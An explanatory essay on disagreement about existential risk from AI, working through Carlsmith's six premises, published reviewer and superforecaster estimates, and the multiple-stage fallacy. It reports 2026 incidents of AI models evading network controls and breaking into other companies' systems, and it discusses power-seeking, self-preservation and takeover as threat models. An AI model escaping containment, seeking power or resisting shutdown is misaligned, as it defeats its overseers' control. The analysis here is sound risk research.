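# Finding where people disagree about existential risk from advanced AI

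## The argument for AI existential risk and how people are asked where they leave it

Existential risk from advanced AI is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A future in which people survive but can never again control their own affairs would count. The debate began in online forums in the 1990s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, and informed people's estimates of the probability still range from almost zero to almost one.

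Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio for their research on neural networks, disagree about the risk that AI will wipe out humanity. LeCun said he was not worried "at all" when Forlini interviewed him for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) covers both Hinton's remarks and the position of Eliezer Yudkowsky, cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone dies. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024, the median answer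 was 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, puts the middle half of the answers between 1% and 25%.

The disagreement reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that both companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss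 of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a doom loop (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*).

Hubinger and LeCun were partly arguing about different things. Hubinger also wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes his worry about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, where AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. In the Forlini interview, LeCun based his reassurance on recent incidents in which AI agents had broken into other companies' computers. He said the agents did what people had asked of them, inside badly built enclosures. A reader could accept both that account of the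 incidents and Hubinger's 10%. To find where the two men disagree, one has to break the argument into its parts.

### The argument in five steps

Most versions of the case for worry reduce to a chain like this:

1. People build AI systems that beat humans at most of the work that gives humans their power.
2. These systems pursue goals, or behave enough as if they did.
3. Some of those goals are not the ones that developers or users intended.
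4. Systems with such goals gather power and resist correction.
5. People fail to stop them, and an existential catastrophe follows.

Each line is a premise: a step that a person can accept, reject or give a probability.

Step 1 requires less than it may seem to. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that an AI can become very dangerous by surpassing enough human abilities, without matching all of them (quoted by CBS News). Some sceptics reply that such systems are many decades away. The physicist Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, grants that they may be right, but notes that the concern would still apply whenever such systems arrive.

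One early objection to step 2 is that software doesn't want anything. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, recalls making roughly this argument to Yudkowsky in January 2025. He now thinks he offered little more than "layer-1" arguments, which have standard rejoinders that a sceptic still has to answer. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, accepts that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but objects to treating AI as though it had preferences at all. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the argument only needs AI to behave as though it had preferences. A player who assumes that a chess program is trying to win will predict its moves well, even though nobody supposes that the program longs to win.

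Misalignment, the subject of step 3, means an AI system pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend, with or without malice. The incidents of summer 2026 show how hard it can be to identify. In July, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Artem Dinaburg, a security specialist interviewed for *AI insiders fear extinction* (Hall, 2026), said that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents. Also in July, Anthropic attributed three break-ins by its own models mainly to operational failures. In September, after finding a fourth, it put more weight on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Its explanation thus moved from one that fits step 5, where human precautions fail, towards one that supports step 3.

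Power-seeking is an AI system gaining or keeping resources, influence or freedom from human control in ways that people did not intend. The usual reason for expecting it is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give an agent similar intermediate goals, such as gaining resources. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* illustrates this with one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Everything could be a red cube, but painting and cutting both use energy and material, so the two people become rivals when these run short. Self-preservation, an AI system acting to avoid being shut down, replaced or altered, fits the same pattern. Even a system with no fear of death has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve its goal, whatever that is, once it is off.

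The strength of this reasoning depends on the kind of goal-pursuit step 2 established. Control over more resources is nearly always useful to a pure utility maximiser, an agent that always takes the action scoring highest on some fixed measure of outcomes. The inference is much weaker if the system has modest goals or pursues them only occasionally. So two people who both accept steps 2 and 3 may have accepted different claims, and will discover this at step 4.

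Step 5 concerns people. The optimists summarised by the Los Angeles Times expect testing and monitoring to catch problems, and note that an AI would need humans to build and operate things in the physical world. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, expects superintelligence eventually but does not believe that machines are trying to take over now or will be soon. He argues that even someone who granted both the motive and the ability would still have to explain how they lead to the death of every last human, and he has never seen anyone do that well. His objection points to a gap in step 5, because many statements of the argument pass quickly from losing control of an AI system to extinction, which is a separate event.

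### Routes that skip steps

A person can reject the middle of this chain and still think the danger is large. In Nielsen's main example, a member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligent system to design a virus as contagious as measles and as lethal as Ebola, and it does. The system's aims match its user's exactly, so the danger doesn't depend on steps 3 and 4. Developers can train models to refuse such requests, but Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt's finding that a few hundred dollars of further training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Nielsen thinks that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and then wrongly dismiss existential risk altogether. He thinks the best sceptical reply is that institutions will deal with the problems as they appear, for instance by screening DNA orders, just as they have dealt with problems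 from most past technologies. He doubts that they can keep up if capabilities jump.

People could lose control to AI gradually, without an attacker or a sudden takeover. David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, told the Los Angeles Times that people are handing more and more power to AI as it automates the economy, including decisions about whom to kill in war. In this scenario, nobody "fails to stop" anything in the ordinary sense, and each transfer of authority may look sensible to the people making it.

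A questionnaire built only on the five steps will record a person who fears bioterrorism as a sceptic.

### What a single probability hides

Public debate mostly focuses on one figure, P(doom), short for "probability of doom". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggests that the figure appeals to people because it saves them from having to keep every part of the question in mind.

People often give the figure without saying what "doom" means or when it would happen. Hubinger's 10% was for the death of all humans within ten years. The AI Impacts question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment. Christiano was talking about loss of control. Marcus, in his headline, denied extinction by 2030, which is compatible with considerable risk after that. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times explainer changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "this decade", which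 most naturally means about four years instead of ten.

A total also conceals the steps that produced it. To combine steps, one needs conditional probabilities, where a conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. With the vertical bar read as "given", the rule for three steps is:

P(all three) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Suppose A is "AI far more capable than people exists by 2100", B is "such AI seeks power in pursuit of misaligned goals", and C is "people fail to stop it, with catastrophic results". The three people below and their numbers are invented.

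| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 80% | 4% |
| B, given A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| C, given A and B | 50% | 2.5% | 50% |
| Overall | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Overall, once A has happened | 25% | 1.25% | 25% |

Ana and Ben agree about A and B. They disagree only about whether people would regain control, and this makes their totals differ by a factor of twenty. Arguing about how fast AI is progressing would be pointless for them, since they already agree on it.

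Chloe's total is the same as Ben's, so a survey that collected only totals would group them together. But Chloe is calm because she doubts that the technology will arrive, while Ben is calm because he trusts people to handle it. If it does arrive, Chloe's figure rises to 25% and Ben's barely changes. Whether A happens is therefore a crux for Chloe but not for Ben. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the risk or narrow the gap between two people.

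The same distinction applies to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that the probability of human extinction is close to one, conditional on someone building superintelligence. Someone could fully accept this and still give a low overall probability of extinction because they expect governments to forbid anyone to build superintelligence.

Conditional questions are easy to answer wrongly. A participant asked about C may picture engineers switching off one of today's chatbots, when the question is about a system that already meets A and B. The product of the probabilities also covers only one route to catastrophe. An overall estimate has to add the risks from misuse and gradual loss of control, without counting the same catastrophe twice.

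### Rejecting a step, doubting it and declining to judge it

Someone who leaves the argument at step 2 may be doing any of several things, and they call for different treatment.

Rejecting a premise means holding that it is false or confused. In the arithmetic, this gives the premise a probability of zero, which makes the whole product zero, and by the ordinary rules of probability no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. Few people mean anything so strong. Often they are rejecting the wording. A participant who says that computers don't want things may well agree that a future system could act persistently towards an outcome, and rewriting the premise in terms of behaviour will show whether the disagreement was real.

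A low probability is a milder position. Evidence can change Ben's 2.5% on C, and one can ask him what evidence would change it.

Some people think a step, or the whole question, is too vague or too unlike anything in experience to be given a probability. The newsletter Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk "completely unquantifiable". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give their reasons at length in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but nobody has records of anything much like extinction by AI. The chance of an asteroid strike can be calculated from a physical model, but there is no comparable theory for AI. They argue that this leaves only guesswork, and that stating it as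 a percentage gives it false authority.

Researchers distort the result if they complete the table by entering such a person at 50% or by dropping them. Entering 50% invents an opinion, and dropping them leaves only people who are comfortable with numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using the estimates in public policy, but not to forecasting AI risk as an academic activity. Their criticism is also less serious for a breakdown than for a total, because even if Ana's 50% and Ben's 2.5% are both poorly founded, comparing them still shows which question the two should discuss.

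### Ways of asking

One person can do this alone. In the conference talk *Will AI end everything?*, the speaker explained the reasoning behind a personal estimate, and listeners most often said that this helped them think about the question for themselves instead of deferring to others. Comparing several people's answers step by step requires structured elicitation, which means collecting judgements by a fixed procedure.

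The best-known precursor to this approach is the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey, Olaf Helmer and others developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. A coordinator then circulates a summary of their answers and reasons, and the experts answer again, usually over several rounds. Anonymity keeps the experts from deferring to a famous or forceful colleague. In the 1970s, reactor engineers contributed the practice of splitting a possible accident into a chain of failures and estimating the probability of each.

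Delphi organisers generally hoped that participants' answers would converge. Researchers on AI risk have often been at least as interested in where participants continue to disagree. They have tried several ways of finding branch points, the steps at which participants who had agreed until then give clearly different answers.

The most direct method is to write the argument out as premises and invite readers to score each one, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did in 2021. The scores can be compared exactly, but they cover only the author's version of the argument. Other researchers have had forecasters and AI specialists exchange reasons and revise their numbers, sometimes in an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to locate and test their disagreement. Interviews work best for people who find a premise vague, because they can dispute its wording,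 but a team can conduct only so many. Surveys reach thousands of people but don't let researchers ask them what they meant. In workshops, participants are given a scenario and work out how governments and companies would react, which is relevant mostly to step 5. Software can enter each person's probabilities into a shared model and calculate which one accounts for most of the disagreement.

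## Carlsmith's six premises and the people who put numbers on them

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the argument into six premises. Carlsmith was then working for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He gave all six the same deadline, 2070, because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether they came true. Each premise after the first assumes that the earlier ones hold:

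1. Timelines: it becomes possible and financially feasible to build what he calls APS systems.
2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they meet in use, than to build ones that would but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. High-impact failures: some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (in 2021 dollars).
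5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

APS stands for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An advanced system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. A planning system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It is strategically aware if that model represents with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and their surroundings. A chess program is not strategically aware, however well it plays, because its model contains only a board.

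Premise 3 is that a flawed system good enough to sell will be much easier to build than an aligned one, which can be true even if alignment is solvable. Premise 4 leaves out misuse, including Nielsen's case of the cult member and the virus. Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking because it produces an opponent that tries to spread and adapts when people try to contain it, whereas contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up but does neither.

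Carlsmith gave the six premises 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

That is the source of his much-quoted 5%. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%, but he didn't specify there which premises' probabilities he had changed. He had always treated the original figure as uncertain, and in the discussion under his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* he gave a range of 0.1% to 40%.

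### Twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review the draft and to put their own probability on each premise. The twelve who let it publish their answers included philosophers, forecasters and researchers on AI risk. They were not a representative sample, so an average of their answers would mean little, and the differences between the answers are more useful.

| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall, by 2070 |
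| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for the last three together | | | >77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
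| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 (software engineer) | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 (computer scientist) | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

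The highest and lowest totals differ by a factor of more than three million. David Thorstad, a philosopher, gives the lowest, one chance in five million, though he thinks APS systems are more likely to arrive by 2070 than Carlsmith does. He starts to disagree at the incentives premise, which he gives 20%, and almost completely rejects the alignment difficulty premise, which he gives one chance in a thousand. He wanted a positive argument for instrumental convergence and didn't find one (he published a longer critique of the idea in 2026). He also doubts that any loss of human power would be permanent, but he is nearly certain that a permanent loss would be a catastrophe.

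The highest estimate is from Soares, whose *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* calls the report clear and well-reasoned. He first differs from Carlsmith on the difficulty of alignment, giving 95% where Carlsmith gave 40%, and his numbers are higher on the later premises too. Much of his pessimism comes from expecting governments and companies to respond so badly that they would fail at alignment even if it weren't very hard. He also doesn't expect a frightening accident to save them, because the AI would have to be strong enough to do enormous damage but weak enough for people to stop, and he thinks few systems would be both.

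David Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both arrive at 2%, but for different reasons, like the invented Chloe and Ben. Wallace's estimate is low because he doubts that APS systems will exist by 2070. If they do exist by then, his figures imply a 17% chance of disempowerment, against about 8% on Carlsmith's, so he is more worried than Carlsmith about the technology itself. The engineer is 90% confident that the systems will be built and 80% confident that aligning them will be much harder than not aligning them, but expects warning signs and corrections to prevent a trillion-dollar failure nine times out of ten.

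Some of the differences may come from reviewers reading the premises differently. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher whose estimate is among the lowest, wrote in *Alignment report reviewer questions* that he wasn't sure what kinds of outcome "disempowerment" covered. He gave the example of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which computer emulations of human brains come to run the economy, and said he could argue either way about whether it counted. Carlsmith agreed that it was an edge case if humans had handed over power through a series of trades that each party accepted. Two reviewers who both put 30% on disempowerment could therefore have different outcomes in mind. Open Philanthropy's summary also notes that the second anonymous reviewer may have misread the premise about catastrophe.

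### Which premise accounts for a gap

Because the final answer is a product, the distance between two people divides neatly among the premises. Write P for Carlsmith's final answer, Q for a reviewer's, and p₁ to p₆ and q₁ to q₆ for their answers on each premise. Then P/Q is the product of the six ratios p₁/q₁, p₂/q₂ and so on. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(P/Q) = log(p₁/q₁) + log(p₂/q₂) + … + log(p₆/q₆)

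Each premise's share of the gap is its term divided by the total. The shares are the same for any base of logarithm. Leopold Aschenbrenner is a convenient example because his figures are identical to Carlsmith's on three of the six premises, either because he copied them or because he happened to agree.

| | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Ratio | Natural log | Share of gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
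| Timelines | 65% | 25% | 2.60 | 0.956 | 42% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 40% | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 65% | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 20% | 2.00 | 0.693 | 30% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 1.90 | 0.642 | 28% |
| All six | 5.14% | 0.52% | 9.88 | 2.291 | 100% |

Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, names correction (whether people could stop a misbehaving system) and catastrophe as his two main disagreements with Carlsmith. Together they make up more than half of the gap between the two estimates, but timelines is the largest single item, and he and Carlsmith spent little of their exchange on it. The disagreement about timelines would end if everyone came to agree that APS systems had arrived. Aschenbrenner's figure would then quadruple to about 2%, Carlsmith's would rise to about 8%, and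 the factor between them would shrink from ten to the four that comes from the questions they argued about.

Their argument about correction comes up again in later exercises. Aschenbrenner argues that the world already contains powerful agents with bad aims, giving China and Amazon as examples, and that competitors, laws and armies keep them in check. A misaligned AI would likewise appear in a world full of other AIs, many of them working for its opponents. It would also need computing hardware, which navies can intercept and missiles can destroy. He thinks takeover requires either a single system that improves so suddenly that nobody can respond ("foom") or many systems that deceive people for years in the same way.

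Carlsmith replies to Aschenbrenner that neither condition is necessary. No single human rules the world, and humans constantly compete with each other, but chimpanzees are still at their mercy. Misaligned AIs could likewise hold one another in check while people lost power to all of them. The systems also wouldn't need to conspire to fail together. If nobody has worked out how to align an APS system, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. The two still disagree about whether people could stay competitive with help from weaker AI tools and their existing military and legal advantages. Carlsmith thinks such advantages would at best give people more time, while Aschenbrenner thinks they would probably be enough.

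They differ on premise 6 partly over values, and no forecast could settle that part of the disagreement. Aschenbrenner thinks the aims of a system nobody managed to correct would probably be only slightly off, and might even be better than human ones.

The same calculation for other reviewers gives the largest shares to different premises. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later left OpenAI over its approach to safety, has a product far above Carlsmith's. Disempowerment accounts for 40% of that gap and alignment difficulty for 29%. For Thorstad, whose product is lower than Carlsmith's, alignment difficulty accounts for 48% and disempowerment for 35%. His share for timelines is slightly negative because his answer on that premise narrows the gap.

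Logarithms have their own bias, because on a log scale the step from 0.001% to 0.1% is larger than the step from 5% to 65%, although the second would matter far more to someone deciding what to do. They also can't be used for a premise that someone gives a probability of zero.

### The superforecasters' scores

Most of the reviewers had thought about AI risk before, and several had built careers on it. To get a different kind of opinion, Open Philanthropy then signed a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company. Good Judgment recruits superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurately forecasting world events months or a few years ahead. Some of those on this project also had expertise in AI.

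They first reviewed Carlsmith's report separately, in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge each other, and where other superforecasters added their judgements. It reopened the questions in May 2023 for a last round of changes. These are the medians of everyone's final answers, with the running product beside them:

| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Running product | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Running product |
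| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters are more pessimistic than Carlsmith on the first three premises, and the running product of their probabilities is twice his. They then judge a trillion-dollar failure much less likely than he does, which brings the running products to 14% for him and 10% for them. Anyone who asked both only about the chance of an enormous AI disaster by 2070 would have concluded that they roughly agreed. But Carlsmith thinks such a disaster would have a 40% chance of growing into permanent disempowerment, while the median superforecaster puts that chance at 5%.

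Part of the remaining gap, over whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, may be philosophical. A superforecaster who puts this at 40% thinks that if AI systems permanently disempowered almost everyone against their wishes, the result would more likely than not fall short of an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considered this substantially an ethical question and saw little reason to defer to forecasters on it.

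The superforecasters' own overall estimate was 1%, five times the product of their medians. The mismatch doesn't by itself prove that anyone was inconsistent, because a product of medians need not equal the median of the products. Suppose three forecasters answer two questions. One says 10% and 100%, another says 100% and 10%, and the third says 10% and 10%. The median on each question is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But the forecasters' individual products are 10%, 10% and 1%, so the median product is 10%.

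Good Judgment also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a separate threshold from APS. The medians were a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Carlsmith wondered whether the two definitions differ enough to explain why the 40% is so far below the 80% for APS systems. He averaged one forecaster's two sets of answers, given for two readings of "strategic awareness", and replaced several of another forecaster's 0.01% entries that didn't match what that forecaster had written.

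Carlsmith moved his estimate only slightly towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he doubted how far a forecasting record on questions about the next few years carries over to questions about 2070. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people are less worried than he is. He still accepted that he had to move somewhat. Higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, so by the rules of probability lower numbers had to make him less confident.

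### Whether splitting the argument lowers the answer

A reader who thinks each of Carlsmith's six premises slightly more likely than not, say 60%, and knows nothing else will arrive at just under 5%, close to his total. Ten premises at 60% would give 0.6%. A forecaster can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a moderate-sounding probability, a danger Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

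Yudkowsky's standard example is a forecast from August 2015. The statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican nominee, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump got through all six. One surprise can't refute a 2% forecast, but we can check the reasoning behind it for the errors Yudkowsky describes. A candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be higher. People tend to forget this and estimate his chance at every stage from what they know today. They also avoid probabilities near 100%, even for steps that would follow almost automatically, and they may overlook ways of reaching the end that skip a stage.

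All three errors could affect estimates for Carlsmith's premises. Someone assigning a probability to premise 5 should imagine a world in which aligning AI has proved much harder than selling it, misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and the institutions meant to prevent such damage have already failed once.

Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a blunter complaint in the discussion under the draft report. He thought the world looked like one heading for this catastrophe. He asked what evidence would ever change Carlsmith's mind if the available evidence left him about 95% confident that it wouldn't happen by 2070. Bensinger conceded that long study can justify such confidence when a claim requires many unlikely things to be true. He gave the example of drawing a ball from an urn with seventeen colours, where nobody should expect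 to get magenta.

Soares's version is that the result depends on which outcome one breaks into steps. Carlsmith lists things that must all go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, but one could also list things that must all go right to prevent it, such as researchers solving alignment in time, every leading developer adopting the solution, and nobody stealing or copying a dangerous system. If six such requirements each had a 60% chance of being met, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be less than 5%. Eli Lifland, another of the reviewers, had a related worry that asking whether we avoid a catastrophe, instead of whether we reach a state in which one is no longer likely, led people to underrate the danger from many separate actors.

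Psychologists have found that people overestimate the chance that every event in a chain will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will. In 1973 Maya Bar-Hillel offered people bets on drawing marbles from bags. Most preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times running from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) over drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red (50%). They also preferred the 50% bet to one on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red (52%). This favours Carlsmith, since writing out a chain corrects the overestimate.

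Other experiments support his critics. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) gave people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each was to blame. With the full diagram, people assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major causes from the diagram, that share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Car mechanics made the same kind of mistake. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) found that people put the chance of a death being from natural causes at 58%, but that their estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. People give more probability to possibilities that are listed separately and too little to those left out, and Carlsmith's premises describe only one route to catastrophe.

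These experiments involved marbles, cars and causes of death, and the researchers could compare answers with known frequencies or with each other. AI catastrophe has no known frequency, so nobody can establish how large the error is in Carlsmith's case.

Carlsmith replied to Bensinger that the worry was legitimate, but he did not accept it as a reason to stop splitting claims up, since an undivided claim can hide how many things it depends on. He added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises, and in terms of how catastrophe could be avoided as well as how it could happen. He also looked for routes to catastrophe that skip his premises. For example, someone might deploy a misaligned system by accident, or build one from scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. He doubted that such routes accounted for more than half of the risk, and predicted that most critics would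 disagree with his numbers as well as his method. Another commenter, an experienced forecaster, said that good forecasters often break questions down, although four steps was the most he could remember using. He said that in geopolitics this usually improves estimates by lowering them, because people are too ready to believe that something dramatic will happen.

The reviewers' figures support Carlsmith's prediction for at least one of his sternest critics, Kokotajlo, who raised the multiple-stage worry himself. Kokotajlo's direct estimate was 65%, and multiplying his six answers still gives 44%. On a logarithmic scale, his different answers on the premises account for about five-sixths of the gap between 65% and Carlsmith's 5%. The method and any missing routes account for the rest. Most other reviewers gave a total that matches the product of their answers to within rounding, which suggests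 that they multiplied, so their totals provide no independent check.

The method matters more for the superforecasters. Multiplying their medians gives a risk 25 times lower than Carlsmith's, while their direct estimate is five times lower. Good Judgment had asked them whether the two approaches gave them different answers.

### Assuming the danger and looking for a way out

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then ask what could make one of the premises false. This requires a sceptic to explain how people survive, which is harder than the usual task of finding fault with someone else's story of destruction.

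They find four main ways humanity could survive. In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard and nobody can build powerful AI systems. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. Under alignment, powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying people. Under oversight, some systems have goals that would lead them to destroy people, but people can reliably detect and disable those systems. The four are modeled as stacked slices of Swiss cheese, a standard image in accident prevention. Every slice has holes, and disaster happens only if there is a path through all the slices.

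The probability of destruction is therefore the product of four failures, each conditional on the ones before:

P(destruction) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban | no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails | neither plateau) × P(oversight fails | all the others fail)

Someone who gives every barrier a 50% chance of holding gets 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Other combinations spread widely:

| Chance that each barrier holds | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
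| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

At each barrier, the pessimist thinks failure is nine times as likely as the strong optimist does. Their estimates of the chance that all four barriers fail therefore differ by a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561. Moderate disagreements at each step can multiply into an enormous one, even without a single crux.

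The three philosophers think the strong optimist is unreasonable. Suppose the two plateaus together give an 80% chance of safety. That leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI, so keeping the total risk below 5% requires more than 75% confidence that alignment or oversight will then work. The philosophers see serious obstacles to both. AI systems will compete with people for resources, and people will try to control them. Oversight has to keep working for as long as the systems exist, and every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch.

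The last argument depends heavily on their time frame, which is a few thousand years. Even a yearly risk of one in a thousand leaves only a 5% chance of survival after 3,000 years. Their totals can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's, because his stop at 2070 and their definition of destruction is different. It covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It leaves out a world in which AI holds political control but people keep a good deal of freedom in their private lives, which Carlsmith could count as disempowerment.

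Starting from danger also doesn't answer Soares, who wanted survival to be the outcome with the long list of requirements. Here survival needs only one success, while destruction needs every barrier to fail, so adding a fifth barrier can only make destruction look less likely. Leonard Dung, one of several philosophers who published comments on the paper, argued that well-behaved AIs might restrain dangerous ones without human oversight, and that there may be other escapes nobody has listed. The method therefore yields an upper bound on the risk. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in their responses to critics, agreed in principle. They compared the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away. The list is incomplete, but if the friend doesn't come, the reason is probably on it. That comparison favors their method, because people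 have a lot of experience with parties and no similar experience with advanced AI. Carlsmith's premises have the opposite gap, since any route to catastrophe he omits would raise the total risk.

Svarc challenged the alignment barrier in *Defending Alignment*, arguing that states have conflicting goals and seek power, yet don't inevitably destroy each other. Cappelen and colleagues replied that peace between states depends on deterrence, which requires roughly comparable strength, and that people may be unable to deter something vastly more powerful than they are. This dispute resembles the one between Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith.

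Kate Vredenburgh objects to the argument's structure in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025). She first adds to the list of catastrophes a future in which AI takes so much of the world's resources that people survive with miserably low wellbeing. She then borrows the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt catastrophe that somebody with central control causes, as in a nuclear war. An accumulative risk builds up as many connected systems grow fragile, until some shock makes them fail together.

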